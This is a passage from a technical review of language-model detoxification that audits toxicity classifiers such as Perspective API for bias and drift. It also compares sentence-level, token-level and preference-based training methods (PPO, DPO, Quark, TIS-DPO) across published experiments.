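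The constructed problem is a worst case, and detoxification looks easier. Exploration is hard when good outcomes are rare, but GPT-2 already produces both toxic and harmless continuations for many prompts. With a well-trained model that is abusive once in a million responses, however, a learner might hardly ever sample the abusive responses it needs to unlearn.

All these results concern total rewards that are sums of step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends the theory for fixed datasets to other ways of combining step rewards and identifies conditions under which learning remains tractable. A safety rule that judges a reply by its worst sentence would combine rewards in one of these other ways.

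### Limits of the derivations for safety

In all these derivations, r is a number assigned to a text. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a veiled threat a score of 0.05 and a blunt but harmless refusal 0.25. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the threat against the refusal by e², or about 7.4. Telescoping sentence rewards have the same optimum, so they produce the same error. DPO trained on the classifier's labels would raise the probability of every token in the threat.

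Even a correct reward does not make abuse impossible. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by positive numbers, so it can still write anything the reference model could. If the reference model gives the insulting reply 10% of the time and the polite one otherwise, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still gives the insult about once in 3,600 replies. A correct reward also does not protect coherence unless it measures coherence or the reference model's probabilities happen to preserve it.

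The proofs describe optima or bound the error when the data cover the relevant text. A training run uses a limited set of prompts and stops before reaching the optimum, and the network generalises in ways these formulas do not describe. Sentence rewards and whole-response rewards have the same optimal policy in theory, but finite runs with each can produce different amounts of toxic text, so measuring the difference requires an experiment.

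## Audits of toxicity classifiers

The objectives in the last section take the reward as given. In detoxification experiments, the reward usually comes from a classifier built to moderate online comments, and the same classifier often scores the trained policy. Its errors therefore affect both what the policy learns and how much safer the policy appears.

### From ratings to a score

To build such a classifier, developers collect comments and ask several people to rate each one. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the rating scheme behind Perspective API, which scored RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. Raters marked each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable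 enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. The researchers published 1.8 million comments rated this way, 8% of which counted as toxic.

The label for a comment is commonly the share of raters who called it toxic. If 8 out of 10 did, the label is 0.8, and developers fit a neural network to predict that number from the text. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of p costs

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

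which is lowest at p = 0.8. Across many similar comments, the network learns the average share. A well-fitted score of 0.8 is therefore a forecast that 8 in 10 raters would object. It does not mean that 80% of the text is toxic, or that the text is twice as harmful as one that scores 0.4. A mild obscenity that almost everyone finds rude can score higher than a threat that half the raters overlook.

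Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective's scores cannot be read as the probability that a comment is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, a balance not found in real forums. If a score of 0.8 meant exactly an 80% chance of toxicity on that dataset, the odds would be 4 to 1. Where only 8% of comments are toxic, as in the published collection, the same score would mean odds of about 0.35 to 1, or a 26% chance.

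The labels also differ from the definition that Jigsaw gives to users. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas either was enough under the rating instructions. Hartmann and colleagues add that the link between rudeness and people leaving is doubtful, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

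### What different classifiers read and label

Perspective scores each text separately, with no information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. If researchers submit only the response, the prompt cannot affect the score. "Yes, all of them" would therefore get the same score whether the question was if the local shops are open or if the members of an ethnic group are criminals, although it is hateful only in the second case.

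Open classifiers of the BERT and RoBERTa type, which are fairly small, have the same limitation. The most used is Detoxify, trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. Newer safety judges, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that check both prompts and responses against a written policy supplied by the user.

| Classifier | Reads | Labels | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
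| Perspective | one text | toxicity and five related attributes, such as insult and threat | no public version number, and Jigsaw can replace the model at any time |
| Detoxify | one text | toxicity as Jigsaw's raters understood it | published weights that researchers can store |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | a prompt, a response or both, with a policy | violations of the policy | published weights, but the result also depends on the policy's wording |

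OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and, as with Perspective, the provider can change the model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both reproducible results and a clear statement of what it measures.

A judge that reads the prompt can in principle recognise when "Yes, all of them" is a hateful reply, but overall accuracy is weak evidence that its verdicts match human ones. In a collection where raters find 8% of comments toxic, a judge that called everything harmless would agree with them 92% of the time. An informative test reports separately how many harmful texts the judge misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, observe that evaluations of safety judges usually report overall accuracy and rarely check whether paraphrasing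 a text changes the verdict.

Their own experiment shows how much language models can differ about what is unsafe. They gave several chat models about 10,000 prompts that resembled risky ones but that automatic classifiers had judged harmless. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of them and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 1.9%. These figures do not measure agreement with people, because refusing a request is a different task from judging a text and the harmless labels came from classifiers. But the gap does show that relying on any one model's verdict in place of human ratings is risky. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them. They also ask researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and prompts.

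### False alarms on identity, dialect and language

A harmless sentence can score as toxic because it names a group of people. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017, Perspective scored "I am a man" at 0.20 and "I am a woman" at twice that. When the researchers repeated the test three years later, the scores for these sentences had improved, but other common sentences still produced false positives and false negatives.

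The bias in these classifiers may come from their training data. In the comments collected by Borkan and colleagues, 28% of those that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% overall. A network can reduce its loss on these data by treating any such mention as evidence of abuse.

Borkan and colleagues measured the effect with 77,000 sentences, which they generated by inserting 50 identity terms into templates. Half were clearly toxic and half clearly harmless. One of their measures is the probability that a harmless sentence with a given term scores lower than a toxic sentence without it. A perfect classifier achieves 1 and a random one 0.5. They compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, for which Jigsaw had added harmless comments containing the affected words.

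| Term | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The first model did worse than chance on harmless sentences containing "homosexual". The sixth did much better, but it showed more bias on real comments than on the templates. Comments that mention black, Jewish or homosexual people were among the worst affected. The bias was larger in comments under 100 characters. The added data helped mainly with these short comments, and results over comments of all lengths changed little. Continuations in detoxification experiments are about as short, so they fall in the range where the bias was worst and where Jigsaw reduced it most.

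A correction in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a multilingual model that Jigsaw introduced in December 2021 for ten additional languages. On the same measure, the model scored 0.5 or less for the Korean and Japanese words for a homosexual person. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Classifiers can also underrate abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

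Audits report that Jigsaw's Perspective classifier disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and that academic classifiers also over-flag the dialect. The choice of raters is one possible cause. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) trained three classifiers on ratings from an LGBTQ pool, an African-American pool and a control pool. The control-pool classifier did comparatively badly on harmless comments containing "gay", "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim". Jigsaw never documented who rated Perspective's training data, so outsiders can measure the classifier's bias against a dialect but cannot tell whether it comes from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

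### Missed harm

Classifiers are much worse at recognising abuse that contains no abusive words. Lees and colleagues tested their models on covert toxicity, such as microaggressions. Even after further training on this task, the best model ranked a toxic text above a harmless one only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Toxic-BERT, an older open classifier, scored 52%.

Classifiers also struggle with harm that depends on background knowledge. *Toxic Bias* describes a study of German Telegram messages in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially lowered the toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues summarise another study, in which Perspective reached an F1 score of at most 0.33 against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the classifier flags.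 If both shares were 33%, two thirds of the flagged tweets would be civil, and the classifier would miss two thirds of the uncivil ones. The score is low partly because toxicity and political incivility differ, but researchers often use toxicity scores to measure such related concepts without saying so.

*Toxic Bias* cites evidence that reordering a sentence or putting it in the passive can change its toxicity score significantly, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Deliberate misspellings and character substitutions reduced the accuracy of every classifier that Lees and colleagues tested.

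### Retraining without notice

Perspective's scores also changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still did.

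Many of the largest changes in toxicity scores were corrections. The score for the sentence opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some prompts with unusual compound swear words rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.7. Jigsaw's changes improved the classifier but made old and new results incomparable.

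HELM, a benchmark that adds new language models over time, had scored each model's outputs when it added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, about six months after HELM began. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

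Classifier drift also changed the scores of detoxification methods. UDDIA, which adjusts token probabilities during generation, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. Comparing a new method's fresh scores with the published figure would have credited that method with up to 9.6 points of improvement that came from the classifier. Drift also affected some methods more than others, so after rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods and a method based on further pretraining looked less toxic.

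Rescoring only the outputs creates another error, because papers report results for toxic and harmless prompts separately. Models looked safer on toxic prompts under the old prompt labels than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too. A likely reason is that the old toxic group includes harmless prompts, such as the one about arthropods, which seldom lead to abusive outputs.

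### The survey by Hartmann and colleagues and the closure of Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues examined how far research depended on Perspective. They searched three databases of academic papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant titles, they obtained the full text of 397 papers, of which 229 used or studied Perspective. They found 12 more by following citations from datasets, for a total of 241.

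| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for comparison with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluation of language models | 61 |
| Measurement in social science | 50 |
| Filtering of training data | 29 |
| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

The first author assigned the categories by hand, mostly from short passages around each mention of the service. Labels from a language model, used as a check, matched 97.2% of the decisions about inclusion but only 80.3% of the categories, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown by category. The categories also do not distinguish papers that used the score as a reward.

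The central argument is that the evaluation was circular, because developers filtered training data with Perspective, trained detoxification methods on its labels and then graded the resulting models with it. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors would score well because the test contained the same errors. Filtering also removed harmless text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people, and later toxicity scores could not measure this loss.

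This position paper's evidence for the loop comes from documented uses, not from an experiment that measures the amplification. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that the many documented faults do not prove Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published model descriptions, datasets and its own bias tests, while closed competitors have released far less to examine.

They use these failures to derive ten requirements for a successor. The technical ones include fixed versions, a stated scope, information about the speaker and context, scores that reflect how much raters agree, and separate tests for each language. The others concern control: independence from any single company, open weights and rating instructions, involvement of affected communities, outside audits, and funding from several institutions.

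Users of Jigsaw's Perspective API need a successor now. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and offers no help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts, between May and August 2026. They released the scores, record identifiers and query times, but not the texts. Perspective has no version numbers, so the query times have to be used instead.

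### Repeating experiments after 2026

The closure of Perspective affects experiments differently depending on how they used its scores. If an experiment used Perspective only to measure results, researchers with access can still rescore stored outputs before the end of the year, but with the current model rather than the original. After that, they can score all the stored outputs with a fixed open classifier, which makes the methods comparable again but cannot confirm the published values. Both options require that the original researchers kept their outputs.

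Experiments that used Perspective as a reward are harder to repeat. PPO, GRPO and GSPO need scores for text that the policy has just generated, so archived scores cannot replace a working classifier. Anyone who has the preference pairs and labels from a DPO experiment can rerun the training without Perspective, and needs a substitute only for the evaluation.

Researchers could train an open model to predict the archived scores and use it as a replacement reward. It would reproduce Perspective's known errors and add its own, particularly on text unlike the archive, which the policy may learn to generate during training. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

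### Fragments and long responses

Sentence rewards require scores for unfinished responses, but the classifier was trained on complete comments, so it scores a fragment as if it were a whole comment. The reward models of Troshin and colleagues are trained on fragments as well. If three rated comments of equal length begin with "You people are" and have labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the squared loss is lowest when the fragment scores 0.5, the average. The score therefore predicts the average label of comments that begin that way. This resembles the value estimate in PPO, except that it is based on how people continued the text rather than how the policy would.

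Sentence rewards also amplify small errors, because each reward is the difference between two scores. If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07. In the reply to the neighbour, the insult's reward of −0.70 stands out, but the rewards of −0.05, 0 and +0.05 for the polite sentences could be noise. The errors in the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, as the scores themselves do, so they distort the credit for each sentence but not the total.

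Perspective returns a summary score for the whole text and span scores for sections within it. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM used the first span score, while RealToxicityPrompts used the summary score. An insult outside the first span might therefore affect only the RealToxicityPrompts result.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its documentation does not mention. At about four characters per token, this is roughly 125 tokens, enough for the usual 20-token continuations and the 80-token reply to the neighbour. In a 400-token response, however, the reward would depend only on the first third, and every later sentence would get a sentence reward of zero, whatever it contained.

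Splitting a long response into sections would fit all of it within the input limit, but each section would lose its context. A whole-comment classifier is therefore most credible on short, self-contained passages with explicit abuse. The audits do not compare its scores on fragments with human ratings of them, so its accuracy on the intermediate texts used for sentence-level rewards is uncertain.

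### Errors in a training target

When a toxicity classifier is only used to compare two models, errors that affect both equally do little harm. Training a model on the classifier's scores raises the probability of whatever scores well, so a rare error can become common. Missing veiled threats barely lowers a classifier's measured accuracy if they seldom occur in comments, but a policy can learn to write them often. For safety, missing harmful text is therefore a more serious error in a reward than flagging harmless text.

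False alarms cause a different problem, because they train the policy to avoid harmless language. If a policy were trained on the 2017 scores for "I am a man" and "I am a woman", the toxicity measured by the classifier would fall as the policy became less likely to mention women.

Preference training depends most on the toxicity classifier correctly ordering the responses that the policy is likely to write, and less on the calibration of its scores. Adding 0.1 to every score changes neither DPO's labels nor GRPO's advantages, because both depend on differences between responses to the same prompt. Stretching part of the scale while preserving the order also leaves DPO's labels intact, but it changes GRPO's advantages.

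A second classifier can reveal errors in the first only if it does not share them. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it probably makes many of the same errors as Perspective. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence of safety than agreement with people who have read the prompt and the response.

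## Experiments that change only how a toxicity score is used in training

Training can apply a toxicity score once per response or after every sentence, and can use it as a number, a rank or the label on a preference pair. Researchers can test the effect of each choice by varying it alone, with the model, prompts and classifier fixed. Few published experiments come close to this, and most of them use models that are now old.

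### One score per response or one per sentence

The 2023 detoxification experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to changing only how a toxicity score is used in training. They trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, with PPO on RealToxicityPrompts, using Perspective scores in two ways. One version gave a reward of 1 minus the toxicity score at the end of each response, and the other rewarded the drop in toxicity after each sentence. Without discounting, both versions have the same best policy, so any difference in results has to come from the learning process. Responses had at most 48 tokens, and the results are averages of three training runs.

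| Training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct two-word strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 |
| whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 |
| sentence reward | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 |

The whole-response reward lowered toxicity by 32% and raised perplexity by 23%, while the sentence-level reward lowered toxicity by 58% and raised perplexity by only 2%. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with the sentence-level reward. Two older methods, GeDi and DExperts, use auxiliary models to steer a model as it generates text, without training it further. They reached toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136 but more than doubled perplexity.

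Wu and colleagues suggest that sentence rewards help because they locate the toxic content. PPO's credit assignment makes this plausible, at least early in training. The prompts are half-sentences of about 12 tokens, so a 48-token response contains roughly the rest of that sentence, one full sentence and the start of a third. Suppose an insult appears in the first 12 tokens and the value model has learned nothing yet. At the common discount of 0.95 per token, the first token receives 57% of a reward given at token 12 but only 9% of one given at token 48. With a whole-response reward, most of the penalty for the insult would therefore fall on the harmless words at the end.

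A good value model would correct this. Because memory was limited, Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 base, a much smaller network than the policy, as the value model. A larger value model might have narrowed the gap.

The two rewards also differ in their average level. The untrained model's average maximum toxicity was 0.192, so its whole-response rewards averaged more than 0.8, while its sentence rewards added up to slightly less than zero. Until the value model has learned to predict about 0.8, PPO reinforces almost every response, including many toxic ones. Normalising the advantages, a common step, would remove only part of this problem, because the last tokens would still get more credit than the first. Some of the measured benefit of sentence rewards may therefore come from this difference in level rather than from the finer scoring. Using minus the toxicity score as the whole-response reward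 would have removed the difference.

The experiment has other limits. Wu and colleagues used Perspective both to compute the reward and to evaluate the result, so a policy that learned faster from its scores could also have learned Perspective's errors faster. Sentence rewards need a classifier call after every sentence, about three per response here, but the versions were compared at equal numbers of training steps, not classifier calls. The responses were also too short to show what happens over several paragraphs, where locating the toxic sentence should matter more but Perspective is less reliable.

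Their other experiment, on long answers to questions, does not isolate the level of the reward, because the two versions also differed in what annotators judged. For one version, annotators marked three kinds of error in parts of an answer or in the whole answer, while the baseline learned from comparisons of complete answers.

### Adding a language model's critique

Wu and colleagues obtained their finer signal by calling the same classifier more often, whereas Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, used a second model. They kept 1 minus the Perspective score as the reward for the whole response and asked a language model, the critic, to mark the spans responsible for that score. The critic received a definition of toxic language, three worked examples, the response and sometimes the Perspective reward. Tokens in the marked spans received an additional reward, weighted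 by 0.5, and PPO maximised the sum of this and the whole-response reward.

With GPT-2 large as the policy and GPT-3.5 as the critic, average maximum toxicity was 0.133 on 10,000 harmless prompts, and 0.7% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. Cao and colleagues list 0.218 and 4.4% for ordinary PPO, but they copied those figures from a 2022 paper. Perspective's scores changed between the two papers, so the comparison may overstate or understate the benefit.

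The experiment with Llama 2 7B is more informative because the team trained both versions. The same model was both the policy and the critic, so the signal did not come from a stronger model.

| Llama 2 7B | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic sample |
|---|---|---|
| instructions and one example in the prompt | 0.409 | 30.9% |
| instructions and three examples in the prompt | 0.426 | 32.5% |
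| PPO with the whole-response reward | 0.276 | 12.5% |
| PPO with the critique added | 0.176 | 3.7% |

Diversity was 0.82 with both forms of PPO. Critiques require extra computation, so Cao and colleagues checked whether this explained the gain by plotting toxicity against the number of arithmetic operations in training. The version with critiques still had lower toxicity at the same number of operations. Wu and colleagues did not make this check for their sentence rewards.

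Cao and colleagues also tested random critiques, which rewarded tokens at the critic's average rate but chose them by chance. Because these did not improve learning, they conclude that the benefit comes mainly from accurate credit assignment. However, random critiques hide which responses are toxic as well as which tokens are, because a polite reply gets about as many rewarded tokens as an abusive one. A stricter control would keep the critic's total reward for each response but spread it evenly over the tokens. If that version learned as well as the original, the benefit would come from the total reward for each response.

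This alternative is plausible because training with the critique alone also beat training with Perspective's reward alone. The critic thus seems to provide a separate assessment of toxicity, as well as locating what Perspective penalised.

Critique rewards, unlike Wu and colleagues' sentence rewards, do not cancel out over a response, so they change which policy is best. In the paper's sentiment task, each token in a negative span lowers the reward by 1 point before weighting. If the toxicity task used the same value, a 10-token insult would lower the weighted reward by 5 points and a 2-token insult by 1 point, even if Perspective scored both responses 0.70. Perspective's reward can vary by at most 1 point between responses, so the critique would dominate the objective. The experiment therefore supports adding a second judge that marks spans, but it cannot show how much of the gain comes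 from scoring tokens rather than whole responses.

Cao and colleagues also report an average maximum toxicity of 0.050 under Wu and colleagues' generation settings, compared with 0.081 for the sentence reward. The 0.081 comes from the original paper, so changes in the classifier over time could account for part of the difference. Cao and colleagues' human evaluation covered only summaries, not the detoxified text.

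### Work on finer rewards since 2025

Brief searches found no repeat of Wu and colleagues' comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies use other training objectives.

*Text Detoxification* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to rewrite toxic sentences. A BERT classifier scores each complete rewrite for harmlessness, and the reward combines this score with a measure of similarity to the original. The reward applies to the whole response, which is a natural choice when each output is a single sentence.

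*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) distributes the reward for a whole response across its tokens. It estimates each token's contribution with explanation methods such as Shapley values, which average the effect of including a token over many combinations of the others. An outer loop then searches for the best weighting of these estimates, training a policy for each candidate weighting. The method needs no extra labels, but the paper studies preference training in general and does not test toxicity rewards.

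The most recent of these studies, *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), uses preference pairs to train the model so that its internal representations of toxic and harmless continuations become hard to tell apart, token by token, instead of adjusting only the probabilities of responses. Based on ablations that remove one component at a time, the researchers attribute the precision of the edits to the token-level design. This supports token-level training for that objective, but it does not answer Wu and colleagues' question about how often to score a response.

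### Keeping the size of the difference between two scores

DPO uses only the order of the two toxicity scores in a pair and ignores the size of the difference. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the lost information back. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = log( r⁺ − r⁻ )

where m is the DPO margin and r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. They describe the offset Δ as the amount by which the policy must favour the better response, so that a bigger difference in quality demands a bigger margin.

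The formula works slightly differently from that description when classifier scores lie between 0 and 1. Two such scores differ by at most 1, so the logarithm of the difference is never positive, and the offset can only loosen DPO's requirement. The offset is −0.51 for a clear pair, with scores of 0.70 and 0.10, and −3.91 for a close one, with scores of 0.12 and 0.10. At the start of training, when m is zero, the coefficient on every token is β × d / (1 + d), where d is the difference between the scores. At β = 0.1, this gives 0.0375 for the clear pair and 0.002 for the close one, while DPO gives 0.05 for both. The offset therefore weakens both updates, but it weakens the close pair's far more, so the clear pair counts about 19 times as much.

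This should help when the scores are noisy. Suppose two responses have true toxicities of 0.12 and 0.10, and the classifier's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier would then label the more toxic response as better in about 39% of such pairs, and DPO would give these nearly random labels full weight.

Amini and colleagues tested both losses on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 2021 model, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.3. They formed the pairs by scoring the model's responses with a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier. For each loss, they tried six values of β from 0.05 to 0.5 and measured average toxicity and KL divergence from the original model. They then looked for the trained models that no other model beat on both measures.

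With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, all the best trade-offs came from the loss with the offset. It almost halved toxicity, while plain DPO stayed close to the original model's toxicity at every β. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to the offset loss, which produced only 57% of the best trade-offs.

With 11% more data, DPO surprisingly went from almost no effect to near parity. Noisy labels would make DPO less efficient but would not obviously cause such a sharp change, so the training settings or chance may also have contributed. The result is good evidence that plain DPO can fail with a few thousand classifier-labelled pairs, but weaker evidence of how much the offset usually helps.

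A follow-up experiment on film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment, shows that the form of the offset also matters. Models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when the offset used the logarithm, but needed a divergence of about 1 when it used the raw difference. All the forms that Amini and colleagues tried did better than plain DPO overall.

### Toxicity values compared with preference pairs

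If preference pairs lose information, a further step is to drop them and use the score itself as the reward. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, state that this is much more effective than pairwise preference when a classifier defines the goal. They reason that preference pairs capture human judgements that nobody can write down as a number, whereas a toxicity classifier already returns one. But the paper's main results tables include no method trained on pairs, so readers cannot see how much the results differed or whether the two methods had equal data. The offset experiment is better evidence that the size of the score difference is useful, because it changes only one term in the loss.

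Meng and colleagues do report a different comparison, between reinforcement learning from whole-response scores and a method with token-level guidance. The guidance comes from a small auxiliary model that reads an unfinished response and predicts the chance that the finished text will pass the toxicity test. The method multiplies the policy's probability for each possible next token by the predicted chance of passing with that token added, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives a target distribution. Suppose the policy follows "Frankly," with "you" 60% of the time and "we" 40% of the time, and the auxiliary model predicts that 50% of the replies continuing with "you" and 90% of those continuing with "we" will pass. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the target probabilities are 45% and 55%. Training then penalises the policy's KL divergence from this target at every token, and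 the researchers update the auxiliary model as the policy changes.

The experiments tested the method on Llama-7B with 32-token continuations. Perspective scored the responses to RealToxicityPrompts, and another classifier scored the responses to ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups.

| Method | Average Perspective score | Toxic responses on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
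| no detoxification | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| reinforcement learning from the score | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| auxiliary model used only during generation | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| training towards the token-level target | 0.259 | 11.0% |

The token-level target did slightly better than reinforcement learning, even though the auxiliary model was trained on less detailed labels. On RealToxicityPrompts, these labels indicated only whether a text scored above 0.1, while reinforcement learning used the full score. A signal for every possible next token may have made up for the coarser labels. However, the comparison changes the training method as well as the level, and the differences of 0.010 and 1.3 percentage points are reported without any measure of variation between runs.

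The researchers also mixed ToxiGen with ordinary Wikipedia text to preserve general abilities. On Falcon-7B, toxic responses fell from 14.0% to 9.8% with reinforcement learning and to 7.3% with the token-level target. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 27.2% to 25.4% with reinforcement learning and to 26.1% with the token-level target. MMLU questions have four options, so all three scores are close to guessing and are weak evidence of how much knowledge the model lost. Llama-7B's MMLU accuracy started higher, at 35.1%, and fell to 33.6% and 33.9%, respectively.

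### PPO, Quark and DPO in one table

*Quark* (2022) introduced a method that falls between using the value of a score and using only the order of two responses. It sorts the model's own samples into bands by toxicity score and trains the model to write text for a given band label. This keeps large differences in score but loses small ones within a band. At generation time, the user asks for the least toxic band. The experiments used between 2 and 10 bands.

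*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists PPO, Quark and DPO for GPT-2 large in one table, but the rows come from different experiments. The *Quark* researchers ran PPO and Quark in 2022. The DPO row comes from *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), whose researchers adapted existing DPO code and evaluated the result under the same generation settings.

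| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic sample | Perplexity | Distinct two-word strings | Origin of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained GPT-2 large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 | *TRACE Back from the Future* |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 | *Quark* |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 | *Quark* |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 | *TRACE Back from the Future* |

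In the version in their main text, Yidou-Weng and colleagues label the 25.4% as average toxicity, which is a different quantity.

DPO appears to be the safest of the three methods, but the ranking depends on the starting point. Cao and colleagues list the same PPO and Quark results beside an untrained GPT-2 large with an average maximum toxicity of 0.527. PPO reduced toxicity by 59% from that figure and Quark by 63%. DPO reduced it by 53% from its own starting point of 0.385, the smallest reduction of the three. Changes in Perspective between the experiments probably explain much of the gap between the two starting points. Such changes affect some methods more than others, so the relative figures are unreliable too. Only PPO and Quark can be safely compared within the table, because the same team ran both. Quark had slightly lower toxicity and perplexity, with equal diversity.

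The perplexity column has a similar problem. PPO seems to have lowered perplexity from 25.57 to 14.27, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest that such low values, together with reduced diversity, indicate repetitive "safe" text. But in Cao and colleagues' table, the untrained model has a perplexity of 11.31, which makes PPO's 14.27 a 26% increase. A change in Perspective cannot explain the difference between the untrained model's two values, because perplexity does not depend on a toxicity classifier. The teams probably computed it differently. The lower diversity scores of PPO and Quark are more reliable evidence of reduced variety, because the untrained model's diversity is nearly the same in both tables (0.87 and 0.85).

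The evidence of lost variety is stronger for DPO. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, DPO reduced the entropy of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, from 52.1 to 39.5. Variety also fell on Gemma-2B, a 2024 model, where DPO reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.222 and the proportion of distinct two-word strings from 0.86 to 0.74. A GPT-4 model rated the DPO text more fluent than the original (3.94 compared with 3.76) but slightly less diverse (2.86 compared with 2.93).

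## Experiments that compare sequence-level and token-level training methods

Most of the evidence on token-level training comes from comparisons of complete methods, which differ in more than whether they train at the sequence or token level. Many of these comparisons measure only which response a judge prefers overall, and a judge may prefer a response that is more useful but no safer.

### Weighted tokens in TIS-DPO

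TIS-DPO, the variant of DPO that gives each token its own weight, has produced some of the largest reported safety gains. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates the weights with two copies of a language model, one that favours preferred responses and one that favours rejected responses. A token's estimated reward r is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first copy to its probability under the second, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. A token in a preferred response gets the weight e^r, which lies between 0.61 and 4.48. A token in a rejected response gets e^(−r), which lies between 0.22 and 1.65. If the insulting reply to the neighbour is the rejected response, the insult can have a weight as high as 1.65 and the polite words can have weights as low as 0.22.

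The researchers tried three ways of making the contrasting copies. The first, which needs the least compute, prompts a single model to act as a harmless assistant for one copy and a harmful assistant for the other. The second fine-tunes one copy on the preferred responses and the other on the rejected ones. The third trains both copies with DPO on the same pairs, but swaps the labels for one of them.

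The experiments used LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic-HH, two collections of response pairs labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmlessness was measured separately by giving the trained models harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench and using Llama Guard to classify each response as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

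| Method | LLaMA2, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA2, Anthropic-HH | Mistral, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| PPO | 78.7 | 71.2 | 84.3 | 65.0 |
| TDPO | 75.9 | 55.9 | 82.3 | 64.8 |
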